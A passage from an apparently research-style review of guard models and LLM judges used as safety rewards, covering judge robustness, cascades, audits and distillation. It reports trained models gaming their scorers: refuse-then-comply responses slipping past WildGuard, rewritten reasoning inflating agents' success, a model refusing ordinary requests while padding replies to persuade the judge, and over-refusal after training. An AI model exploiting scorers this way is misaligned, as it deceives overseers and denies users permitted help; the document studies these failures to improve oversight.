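Hiding the question from a judge should help if the question distracts it. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. False acceptances fell from 87.6% to zero on a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on broader reasoning questions. Hiding the request is riskier for a harm scorer, which can't judge a response such as "yes, mix those two" without it. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of seven safety judges on Chinese text, argues for judging the request and response together. A compromise is to give the scorer a plain description of what the user wanted instead of the user's own wording. Zhou and colleagues did this but didn't test whether it makes the verdicts more robust.

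The case for hiding the trained model's reasoning from the judge is stronger. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested judges on 800 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning to claim progress that had not happened, and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. The share of failed tasks that the judges passed rose by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and another model. Confident wording without false claims raised it by 5 to 10 points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the reasoning reduced one increase from 27 points to 18. These judges assessed success, not harm, and the results don't include a direct test of removing the reasoning. Still, a scorer that never sees the reasoning can't be misled by it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment already hides the reasoning, but this means the reward can't penalise harmful details in it.

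A developer can also mark the response as data by putting a label at each end and reminding the scorer not to follow instructions between the labels. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that read outside text, includes this kind of defence, but it has not yet been shown to work for harm scorers. A heading alone is probably not enough, since Selene Mini's prompt put the response under its own heading and the note still reversed the model's verdicts.

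### Narrower questions and more scorers

The best evidence for changing the judge's question comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o-mini with two rubrics. The general rubric already warned that a response could begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. The shorter one told the judge to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. An opening refusal changed 19.9% of verdicts with the general rubric and 1.7% with the shorter one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest going further and asking whether a response contains one particular kind of harm, much as OpenAI's propositions do, but they didn't test this.

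Asking the same judge several times barely improves its accuracy, because most of its errors are systematic. Taking a majority vote over three readings only reduced GPT-4o-mini's error rate from 19.9% to 18.2%. When Zhao and colleagues combined written reasoning with a vote over five answers, the false acceptance rate of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Combining different models offers more protection if their weaknesses differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant formed juries of models that decided by majority vote. The most robust jury had three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases, but apologies and the order of the responses still influenced its verdicts. Scorers can also share weaknesses. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. If the two models' errors had been independent,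 it would have missed about three.

### Training the scorer on altered responses

Developers who can fine-tune a scorer can add the altered responses to its training data. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these openings as wrong and mixed them with 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, which were not in the training data. The smaller, seven-billion-parameter judge agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

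Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give every paraphrase of a response a similar score, without any new human labels. Training towards the average score made the guards too likely to label responses safe, so the final method used a more cautious target. Averaged over three levels of confidence, the share of responses with a reversed label fell from 51% to 18% for Llama Guard 3 1B and from 35% to 7% for ShieldGemma 2B. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose slightly for both.

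The improvement was less even on styles absent from training, such as legal language. For Llama Guard 3 8B, reversals of confident "unsafe" labels fell from 58% to 37%, but reversals of confident "safe" labels rose from 6% to 10%. A guard trained this way still needs testing on new styles, with both harmful and harmless responses. *Who Judges the Judges?* reports that one guard caught most of the harmful responses in several role-play formats but also flagged nearly 99% or more of the safe ones, an error that testing on harmful responses alone would have missed.

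## What happens when the same model is trained on each kind of score?

Altering responses by hand can reveal a weakness in a scorer, but only training can show whether a model will learn to exploit it. In their study of Jev, Lee and colleagues trained the same models on the same pool of prompts with six different rewards, then measured how safe and useful the models became.

### One recipe, six rewards

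The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each run used the 300 steps of GRPO described earlier. They froze the original parameters and trained an adapter, a much smaller set of added parameters. They ran every setting with two random seeds, which changed the order of the prompts.

| Name of the reward | Reward for a response to a harmful prompt | Models |
|---|---|---|
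| Jev probability | 1 minus Jev's harm probability | Both |
| Jev probability + helpfulness | The same | Both |
| Jev label | 1 if Jev's harm probability is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | Llama |
| WildGuard probability | 1 minus WildGuard's harm probability | Llama |
| gpt-4o-mini label | 1 if gpt-4o-mini finds no harm, otherwise 0 | Both |
| Jev with referral | Jev's probability if Jev is confident, otherwise gpt-4o-mini's label | Both |

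In the second setting, the reward on borderline and ordinary prompts combined a helpfulness score with the usual reward for not refusing. Jev detected refusals in every run except WildGuard's. The researchers didn't use gpt-4o-mini to detect refusals because it was only 27% to 37% accurate on refusal questions where Jev was unsure. The gpt-4o-mini runs therefore test an LLM judge only on harmful prompts.

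Jev and WildGuard both supplied probabilities, so a difference between their runs probably comes from the scorers. The same is true of the runs in which Jev and gpt-4o-mini both supplied labels. WildGuard and gpt-4o-mini can't be compared in this way, because their runs differ in both the scorer and the form of the reward.

### Confident misses before training

Jev's confidence in a verdict is the larger of its harm probability and 1 minus that probability. Lee and colleagues called a verdict confident if its confidence was at least 0.93, the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of Jev's confident verdicts on 100 labelled responses were correct. So a confident miss is a harmful response to which Jev gives a harm probability of about 0.07 or less.

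The researchers then scored 1,609 other responses with human labels, 267 of them harmful. Jev's scores were uncertain for 19.4% of the responses. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the two guards' thresholds so that the guards' scores counted as uncertain equally often.

| Scorer | Confident misses | Confident false alarms | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 | 0 | 0.014 |
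| Llama Guard 3 8B | 29 | 4 | 0.049 |
| WildGuard | 33 | 1 | 0.056 |

Jev was the best calibrated of the three but made about as many confident misses as the others. Its 30 confident misses were only 2.3% of its roughly 1,300 confident verdicts, but they were one in nine of all the harmful responses. Among the guards, WildGuard missed 16 of the same 30 responses, and Llama Guard 3 missed about as many.

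Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 cut Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but left 63% of all responses without a confident verdict. A new version of Jev made almost as many confident misses as the earlier one (29 versus 30).

Adding claims of safety, opinions or appeals to authority to harmful responses reversed at most 1.7% of Jev's "harmful" verdicts, and none of the confident ones.

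### The share of harm and the amount

Lee and colleagues measure the share of harmful responses that the scorer confidently passes. This share can rise simply because training has removed the harm that the scorer catches, as in the Qwen Team's experiment. They therefore also measure the amount, which is the number of these confident misses as a percentage of all responses to harmful prompts. An invented example with 1,000 responses to harmful prompts shows the difference.

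| | Harmful responses | Confidently passed | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Late, without exploitation | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Late, with exploitation | 60 | 30 | 50% | 3.0% |

The share rises in both late cases, but the model writes more of the harm that the scorer misses only in the last one. Lee and colleagues treat a statistically significant rise in the amount of this missed harm as the sign of exploitation.

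The researchers identified harmful responses with two reference scorers, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-120b, which had no role in the reward. They compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. In one Llama run trained on Jev's probability, the share of responses that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful fell from 10.3% to 3.0%. The share of those harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%. Because there were fewer harmful responses, the ones Jev confidently passed still fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all responses.

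### Results after 300 steps

The next table gives the results for both seeds. The HarmBench column shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that the model carried out, according to the benchmark's own classifier. StrongREJECT is a second harm benchmark, on which lower scores are also better. The refusal column covers OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 prompts that tests for over-refusal. For the last column, gpt-oss-120b compared the trained model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of the original model.

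| Model and reward | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, before training** | 28.7% | 0.018 | 28.7% | 50% |
| Jev probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 0.009, 0.013 | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev probability + helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 0.004, 0.006 | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Jev label | 16.3%, 16.7% | 0.021, 0.022 | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| WildGuard probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 0.046, 0.031 | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
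| gpt-4o-mini label | 6.0%, 7.7% | 0.029, 0.027 | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
| Jev with referral | 2.3%, 9.7% | 0.006, 0.015 | 49.7%, 39.3% | 17.0%, 26.2% |
| **Qwen, before training** | 24.0% | 0.051 | 17.9% | 50% |
| Jev probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 0.007, 0.001 | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Jev probability + helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 0.001, 0.009 | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |
| gpt-4o-mini label | 17.0%, 19.7% | 0.048, 0.086 | 19.2%, 15.5% | 17.8%, 25.6% |
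| Jev with referral | 6.0%, 23.7% | 0.001, 0.056 | 74.3%, 17.7% | 13.3%, 20.0% |

Training on Jev's probability together with the helpfulness score gave the best overall result on Llama. HarmBench attack success fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%, and the model's ordinary answers beat the original model's slightly more than half the time. Without the helpfulness score, those answers won only 22.7% and 34.1% of comparisons and averaged only 183 and 283 tokens, compared with 444 before training. The harm reward was the same in both settings, so a harm score that makes a model safe can still leave it much less useful. On Qwen, adding the helpfulness score recovered most of the loss.

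Small differences in the table mean little because the results varied so much within a run. In the second Llama run with Jev's probability, HarmBench attack success rose from 1.3% after 200 steps to 15.3% after 300.

### Why a label did worse than a probability

Lee and colleagues found exploitation that benchmarks alone would not have exposed. The table below shows how much confidently passed harm each reference scorer counted in the Llama runs, early and late in training.

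| Reward | Qwen3Guard's count | gpt-oss-120b's count |
|---|---|---|
| Jev probability | 1.48% → 0.54%, 1.74% → 1.30% | 0.70% → 0.44%, 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev probability + helpfulness | 1.25% → 0.47%, 1.43% → 0.47% | 0.45% → 0.41%, 0.84% → 0.45% |
| Jev label | 2.41% → 3.93%, 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.42% → 1.98%, 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard probability | 0.27% → 0.21%, 0.16% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01%, 1.18% → 1.54% |
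| gpt-4o-mini label | 1.67% → 2.71%, 2.17% → 2.60% | 1.03% → 1.17%, 1.41% → 1.29% |
| Jev with referral | 1.58% → 2.59%, 1.65% → 2.27% | 1.03% → 1.11%, 0.92% → 1.19% |

With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount measured by Qwen3Guard fell in all 11 runs, including those on Qwen and three with other training settings. Seven of these decreases were statistically significant. When the researchers turned the same probability into a label, the amount rose significantly in both runs. HarmBench attack success still fell below its starting level, so a team that looked only at that benchmark would have accepted the label as a reward.

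One cause may be that a label carries less information than a probability. All eight responses to a prompt earned the same reward in 92% of the groups when Jev gave labels, compared with 70% to 75% when it gave probabilities. Lee and colleagues add that the remaining groups get too large a signal, because labels of 0 and 1 are much further apart than typical probabilities. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which should cancel that difference in scale.

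Another possible cause is that labels, unlike probabilities, score a clear refusal the same as a subtly harmful response that falls on the safe side of the threshold. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The rise may also be concentrated in medical and mental health prompts. By Qwen3Guard's count, it was significant only on those prompts, where the amount grew by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points with Jev's labels. On the other prompts it grew by just over one point. However, the researchers made this split after seeing the results, and gpt-oss-120b's count showed no significant change on the health prompts.

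### Training on an LLM judge's verdicts

The gpt-4o-mini runs are the study's most direct test of an LLM judge. On Llama, HarmBench attack success fell to 6.0% and 7.7%, while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard barely changed. The StrongREJECT score got worse, from 0.018 to 0.029 and 0.027. On Qwen, attack success fell only from 24.0% to 17.0% and 19.7%, whereas training on Jev's probability brought it to about 5%. That training also made Qwen refuse far more often, so part of its safety advantage came with a loss of usefulness.

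Training Llama on the judge's scores was unstable. After 100 steps, HarmBench attack success was 4.0% in one run and 73.0% in the other, compared with 28.7% for the untrained model. After 200 steps, the figures were 27.3% and 1.7%. Labels probably contributed to the swings, but the runs with Jev's labels never became as unsafe. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether gpt-4o-mini's verdicts or the random seed caused the worst collapse in safety.

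These results leave open whether LLM judges make worse rewards than smaller scorers. When both scorers gave labels, gpt-4o-mini did better than Jev on HarmBench and slightly worse on StrongREJECT. Its disadvantage against Jev's probability may therefore come largely from giving a label instead of a probability. A developer could read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from many judges, as OpenAI does for its propositions, but no run tested gpt-4o-mini this way. gpt-4o-mini was also a small model from 2024, and the study never used a frontier judge as the reward.

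The amount of confidently passed harm is less informative for gpt-4o-mini because this judge gave no probabilities, so the measure appears to count harm that Jev would have passed confidently. This amount rose on Llama by Qwen3Guard's count and fell on Qwen, but no change was significant.

Sending only Jev's doubtful cases to gpt-4o-mini did not clearly make Llama safer, and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 49.7% and 39.3%. False alarms by gpt-4o-mini are a likely reason. In a later check of 40 doubtful responses, it flagged seven of the nine harmful ones but also 18 of the 31 harmless ones.

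### How WildGuard's blind spot grew

By most measures, WildGuard looked like a good reward. HarmBench attack success fell to 4.0% and 6.3%, and the model stayed more useful than when trained on Jev's probability alone. The share of responses that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful fell from 8.8% to 0.4% in the first run.

The count by gpt-oss-120b was much less favourable. The amount of harm that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in the first run, and rose less clearly in the second. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then complied. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. The StrongREJECT scores also got worse, which supports gpt-oss-120b's count.

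Eiras and colleagues had already found that WildGuard passed harmful responses surrounded by refusal-like text. The model in training seems to have found a similar weakness by itself. A developer who checked the run with Qwen3Guard alone would have missed it, because the two guards share that weakness. The evidence comes from one guard, the increase was significant in only one run, and nobody checked the responses by hand.

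### What people made of the passed responses

Lee and colleagues gave their two annotators 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs with Jev's probability and a stronger KL penalty. The sample deliberately included many on which the scorers disagreed.

| Group of responses | Number | Harmful by the final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both pass | 98 | 0.1%, after adjusting for the sampling |
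| Jev confidently passes, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 13.3% |
| Jev is unsure | 40 | 22.5% |
| Jev confidently flags | 2 | Not reported |

Only eight of the 60 responses Qwen3Guard flagged were harmful by the human label, and the researchers estimate that the reference scorers overstated confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. The true percentages in these runs were therefore probably well below those given earlier. But the audit covered only the end of training, so it can't confirm that they fell.

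Ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful by the final label, and LLM judges also missed almost all of them. gpt-4o-mini flagged none. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, two far stronger models, both flagged the same single response. If the labels are right, sending such responses to a frontier judge would have removed very little of the remaining harm.

The labels are open to doubt, though. The two annotators agreed only a little more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Where they disagreed, the researchers used the label of one designated annotator, and none of the ten responses had a "harmful" label from both. The frontier judges may have missed the same harms as Jev, or their judgments may have matched the other annotator's labels on borderline cases. Ten responses are too few to tell which explanation is right.

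The training results also come from only two seeds per setting, which is too few when a single run can swing by 70 percentage points. Updating all the parameters of a larger model might give different results. The two reference scorers can also miss the same harm as the scorers they check, which happened with Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. No count includes harm that both references miss.

### Changing the guard

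Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with three guard models. They wanted a model that works well behind a filter, so their reward was the distance between the guard's harm probability and 0.5. A clearly harmful response received the same reward as a clearly safe one, because the filter would block it. GPT-4.1 then scored the responses that passed the filter, and blocked responses counted as harmless but unhelpful.

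| Guard | Harm score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, 8 billion parameters | 0.19 → 0.03 | 2.72 → 2.75 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 0.46 → 0.11 | 2.99 → 2.10 |
| Granite Guardian HAP, 125 million | 0.50 → 0.14 | 3.02 → 2.71 |

The starting scores differ because each guard blocks different responses. Harm fell with all three guards. The main difference was in helpfulness, which held steady with Llama Guard 2 and dropped sharply with ShieldGemma 2B. A test of safety alone would have missed this. Ball and Haupt suggest that the smaller guards were too weak for the task, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest guard reduced helpfulness less than ShieldGemma did.

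### Changing the judge

In comparable experiments, LLM judges have scored general quality or mathematics instead of harm. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained smaller judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's quality scores, used the judges' scores as rewards, and had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting models. When the judges gave their scores immediately, the trained models earned ever higher rewards, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for them eventually fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed it, and giving a judge a detailed rubric for each request didn't prevent it.

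Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but the problem remained. Liu and colleagues read one such model's responses and found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text to convince the judge that the refusal was right. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to a much stronger model's about 90% of the time. A harm judge might be even easier to persuade, because refusing is often the correct answer to a harmful prompt.

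Tests on fixed responses had not predicted the difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, slightly higher than the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning. Yet the scores gpt-oss-120b gave to the trained models collapsed only for those trained with the judge without reasoning.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a closer link between accuracy and exploitation. He trained small models with GRPO on school mathematics problems, with a judge that saw the solution but not the correct answer. Wang measured the depth of exploitation as

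$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

where $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and $F$ is the share it accepts later. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table gives results for a trained model with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of test problems at the start. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one.

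| Judge | AUC before training | Depth of exploitation | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% |

Across 12 pairings of judge and trained model, more accurate judges were exploited less, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, so the strength of the link is uncertain. Larger judges did better within each family, but judges with seven or eight billion parameters from different families ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

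Even the best judge only kept the model's accuracy from falling. Accuracy stayed flat while the judge accepted more and more answers, including a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge's errors caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller model made no clear gain even with correct rewards.

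Wang used no KL penalty and no judge that reasoned, and harm is less clearly defined than a correct answer in arithmetic. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also trained on mathematics and found that the model exploited the more accurate of two judges in all three runs, but the other in only one. The starting models were the same for both judges, but the more accurate judge was much more likely to accept certain empty responses, such as a lone bracket.

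## Can a cheap guard and a strong judge share the work?

A training program can use both a small guard and a strong judge. In a cascade, the guard scores every response and the judge rescores only the doubtful ones. The judge can also check a random sample of the responses the guard has passed, or label the guard's training data. Alternatively, the guard can score harm while the judge scores refusals and helpfulness.

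### What a cascade costs

The guard first gives each response a harm probability $p$. The program accepts this score if the guard's confidence reaches a threshold, such as Jev's 0.93. Otherwise it calls the judge. The expected cost per response is

$$c = c_g + q\,c_j$$

where $c_g$ is the cost of a guard call, $c_j$ is the cost of a judge call and $q$ is the share of responses referred to the judge. The table applies this to the run of 76,800 responses at the token prices given earlier.

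| Responses referred | Cost per response, Opus 5.5 as judge | Run with Opus 5.5 | Run with Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guard alone) | \$0.0001 | \$8 | \$8 |
| 20% | \$0.0029 | \$223 | \$13 |
| 60% | \$0.0085 | \$653 | \$24 |
| All, without a guard | \$0.0140 | \$1,075 | \$27 |

The guard costs so little compared with Opus that the saving depends almost entirely on $q$. With Haiku as the judge, a cascade that refers 60% of responses saves only \$3.

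Referring fewer responses to the judge also shortens the wait. The hosted judge in the earlier example needed four rounds of 64 calls per step. At 20% referral, about 51 responses need the judge, so one round is enough. At 60%, the program needs three rounds.

Doubtful responses tend to take longer than average to judge, so real savings are smaller than the formula suggests if $c_j$ is averaged over all responses. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent 24% of a benchmark's comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. This added 433 seconds when they chose the most uncertain comparisons and 254 seconds when they chose the same number at random.

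### How well cascades work

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result, from a cascade that picked the better of two responses. Jev scored the responses first and, using a threshold fixed in advance on other data, referred 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The cascade was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of tasks, where Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but referred 74% of pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. A developer therefore can't assume that a referral rate measured on one kind of text will hold for another.

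Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found smaller gains in accuracy. They tested cascades on nine sets of human-labelled text, including essays, dialogues and chatbot answers. Cascades that started with Jev never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold on the test data. But in their main comparison, a cascade matched the best LLM judge on seven of the nine sets for less than half its cost. Both studies support using a cascade to save money, but they give little reason to expect better verdicts than those of the best available scorer alone.

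*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a more careful way to choose the threshold. Developers start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they use human-labelled examples to calculate an upper bound on how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people, and they stop before the bound exceeds a chosen limit. In a test on chatbot conversations, the researchers used 500 labelled examples and aimed for 85% agreement with people. The cascade met this target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. In the cascade, GPT-4 supplied 17.5% of the verdicts and cheaper models supplied the rest.

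The cascade reached this level partly by leaving 37% of the examples unjudged. In training, those responses would have no reward, and the program would have to leave them out of their groups. To measure each judge's confidence, the method prompted it five times with different sample annotations, which made the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as prompting GPT-4 once per example. With one prompt per judge, the cascade cost 34% less than GPT-4 and still judged 61% of the examples.

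A guarantee of overall agreement is also a weak guarantee about harm, because when harm is rare, a scorer that passes everything matches human judgments most of the time. A developer who wants to limit missed harm would have to set a separate limit for harmful responses, which requires many more labelled examples of harm. The guarantee also depends on the labelled examples resembling the responses the cascade will score later. It held when Jung and colleagues took the labelled examples from one group of chatbots and the test examples from another, but they didn't test it on a model that was learning from the cascade's verdicts.

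Xu and colleagues used a cascade in online training, though for general quality rather than harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four responses per prompt. A fast reward model compared the responses in pairs and estimated how much each pair differed from its training data. DeepSeek-R1 judged the pairs whose estimated difference was above a threshold.

| Reward | Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
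|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 24.5% |
| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% |
| Cascade, random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| Cascade, most uncertain pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% |

Choosing uncertain pairs worked better than choosing at random, but the differences are small and the table has only one result per setting. No run used DeepSeek-R1 for every pair, so it is unclear how much of the judge's benefit the cascade kept.

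### Mixing two scales

A cascade can distort the ranking within a group when the guard returns probabilities and the judge returns labels, as in Lee and colleagues' runs with referral. A plain refusal with a harm probability of 0.02 gets a reward of 0.98. A doubtful response with a probability of 0.45 goes to the judge and gets a reward of 1 if the judge labels it safe. If the other seven responses in the group are refusals with rewards of 0.98, GRPO gives the doubtful response an advantage of +2.65 and makes it more likely.

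This is less of a problem if the judge returns a probability, although the two scorers may still use the scale differently. Another option is to send all eight responses to the judge whenever any of them is doubtful. But if each response independently has a 20% chance of being doubtful, 83% of groups contain at least one, and most of the saving disappears. Doubtful responses probably cluster on certain prompts, which would lower that figure.

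### Harm that never reaches the judge

A cascade can't catch a harmful response that the guard confidently passes, because that response never reaches the judge. Suppose the model writes 1,000 harmful responses, and the guard confidently flags 600, confidently passes 100, and sends the uncertain 300 to the judge. If the judge catches 90% of those 300, it misses 30, so the cascade misses 130 in total, and it would still miss 100 with a perfect judge.

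A stricter threshold makes this remainder smaller but sends more cases to the strong judge. In Lee and colleagues' offline test, Jev's confident misses became rare only when 63% of cases were referred. A stricter first scorer has a similar effect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studied cascades in which a small model answers mathematics problems and a verifier decides which answers to accept. On hard problems, gpt-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers as the verifier. The stronger gpt-4.1 accepted only about 5%, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

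Uncertainty may also be a poor guide to errors about harm in particular. On the safety questions in one of Xu and colleagues' benchmarks, referring the most uncertain 42.5% of comparisons to the strong judge raised accuracy from 89.4% to 90.0%. Referring the same number at random raised it to 91.6%, so many of the reward model's errors were probably in comparisons with low uncertainty. On a second benchmark, selecting by uncertainty did slightly better than selecting at random (92.7% against 91.6%).

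OpenAI uses a different rule for part of its deployment filtering. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall select texts about the subject, and Safety Reasoner, the company's internal reasoning guard, then reviews them. A harmful answer about biology that looks harmless can still reach the stronger model, because the classifier only has to detect the topic.

The same rule would save less computing power in safety training, because developers choose prompts on dangerous subjects and most responses would go to the judge. Even in deployment, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user reads the answer, but a training program can't postpone the score without delaying the update. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for the two stages together.

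### Random checks on what the guard passes

We can't tell from the guard's own scores how much harm it confidently passes. Rajput and colleagues showed this with a seven-billion-parameter model that answered school mathematics problems. When gpt-4o-mini rejected an answer, a second model supplied a replacement, and the researchers retrained the first model on the replacements. Throughout the experiment, gpt-4o-mini estimated that about 3% of the final answers were wrong. The true figure ranged from 14% to 32%, because the retraining made the model worse and gpt-4o-mini accepted many of its mistakes. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

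To measure the harm that remains, a developer can take a random sample of the responses the guard has confidently passed and send them to the judge. If a share $u$ of the passed responses is harmful and the judge recognises all of it, the chance of finding none in $n$ checks is $(1-u)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $u$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

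If the judge checks 500 responses and finds no harm, the bound is about 0.6%. If it finds two harmful responses, the bound rises to about 1.3%. Jung and colleagues use the same kind of exact binomial bound to set their thresholds.

Whether a bound of 0.6% is low enough depends on how common harm is. If 1% of all responses are harmful, and the guard confidently passes most responses with 0.6% of those being harmful, it could pass more than half of the harmful responses. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks that find no harm, which would cost \$42 with Opus 5.5, compared with \$7 for 500.

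The harm that the judge itself misses is a bigger problem than the cost. If the judge recognises only half of the harm that the guard passes, 500 clean checks give a bound of about 1.2%, and if it recognises a tenth, about 6%. Such low recall is possible, since the frontier judges in Lee and colleagues' audit caught only one of ten confident misses that had a human "harmful" label. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap outside safety. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of cases, when independent errors would have produced about 50%.

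People therefore also need to label some of the sampled responses, including some that the judge rates as safe. They should also review the responses the judge flags, because a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about five harmless responses in 500, which could look like a serious failure of the guard.

The sample has to be recent because the model keeps changing. Five hundred checks spread over all 300 steps could miss a blind spot that the model began to exploit near the end. Taking all 500 from the last 50 steps would cover about 4% of the 12,800 responses written in those steps. This is enough to estimate a rate but does little to correct the reward, since about 24 of every 25 confident misses would still get a high score.

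### Training the guard on the judge's labels

With distillation, the judge does its work before reinforcement learning starts. The developer collects responses, has the judge label them under the content policy, and fine-tunes a small guard on the labels. Labelling 20,000 responses with Opus 5.5 at \$0.014 each costs \$280. Because no training step needs the labels immediately, the developer can use batch processing, which is discounted and lowers the cost to \$140. The guard can then score a whole run for about \$8.

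A distilled guard can come fairly close to its teacher on ordinary tests. In Meta's English tests, the compressed Llama Guard 3 1B had an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.939 for its 8B teacher. Liu and colleagues' 1B guard came within two points of their 8B guard on responses.

A guard and its teacher can have similar F1 scores and still make different decisions. Two scorers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of responses. A developer should therefore measure agreement directly on new responses, especially those that the judge labels harmful. Even high agreement may not be enough, since models in training exploited the small judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues had trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b.

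Distillation also makes random checks less informative if the same judge both trains the guard and checks it. A guard that has learned the judge's mistakes will pass the same harmful responses, and the judge will then approve them in the check. Such links between a guard and a judge can be hard to notice. For example, Perplexity's Decider, the second scorer that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, was trained partly on labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger relative of one of the judges in their comparison. A different model family, or people, should do the checking.

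A distilled guard, like an ordinary one, needs retraining when the content policy changes. The developer can have the judge relabel the stored responses under the new policy, for another \$140 to \$280, and fine-tune the guard on the new labels. But the stored responses may contain few examples of what the new rule covers, so the developer may need to generate more. Until the new guard is ready, the judge can score the affected kinds of response directly.

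A guard can also become less accurate when the content policy stays the same, because the model's responses drift away from those in the guard's training data. Xu and colleagues' reward model was more uncertain on unfamiliar benchmarks than on data like its training set, and less accurate where it was more uncertain. In a cascade, drift towards responses the guard is uncertain about raises the referral rate, which takes more compute but lets the judge score more of the unfamiliar text. If the responses instead drift towards harmful text that the guard rates as safe, the referral rate may fall, just as it would if the model had become safer.

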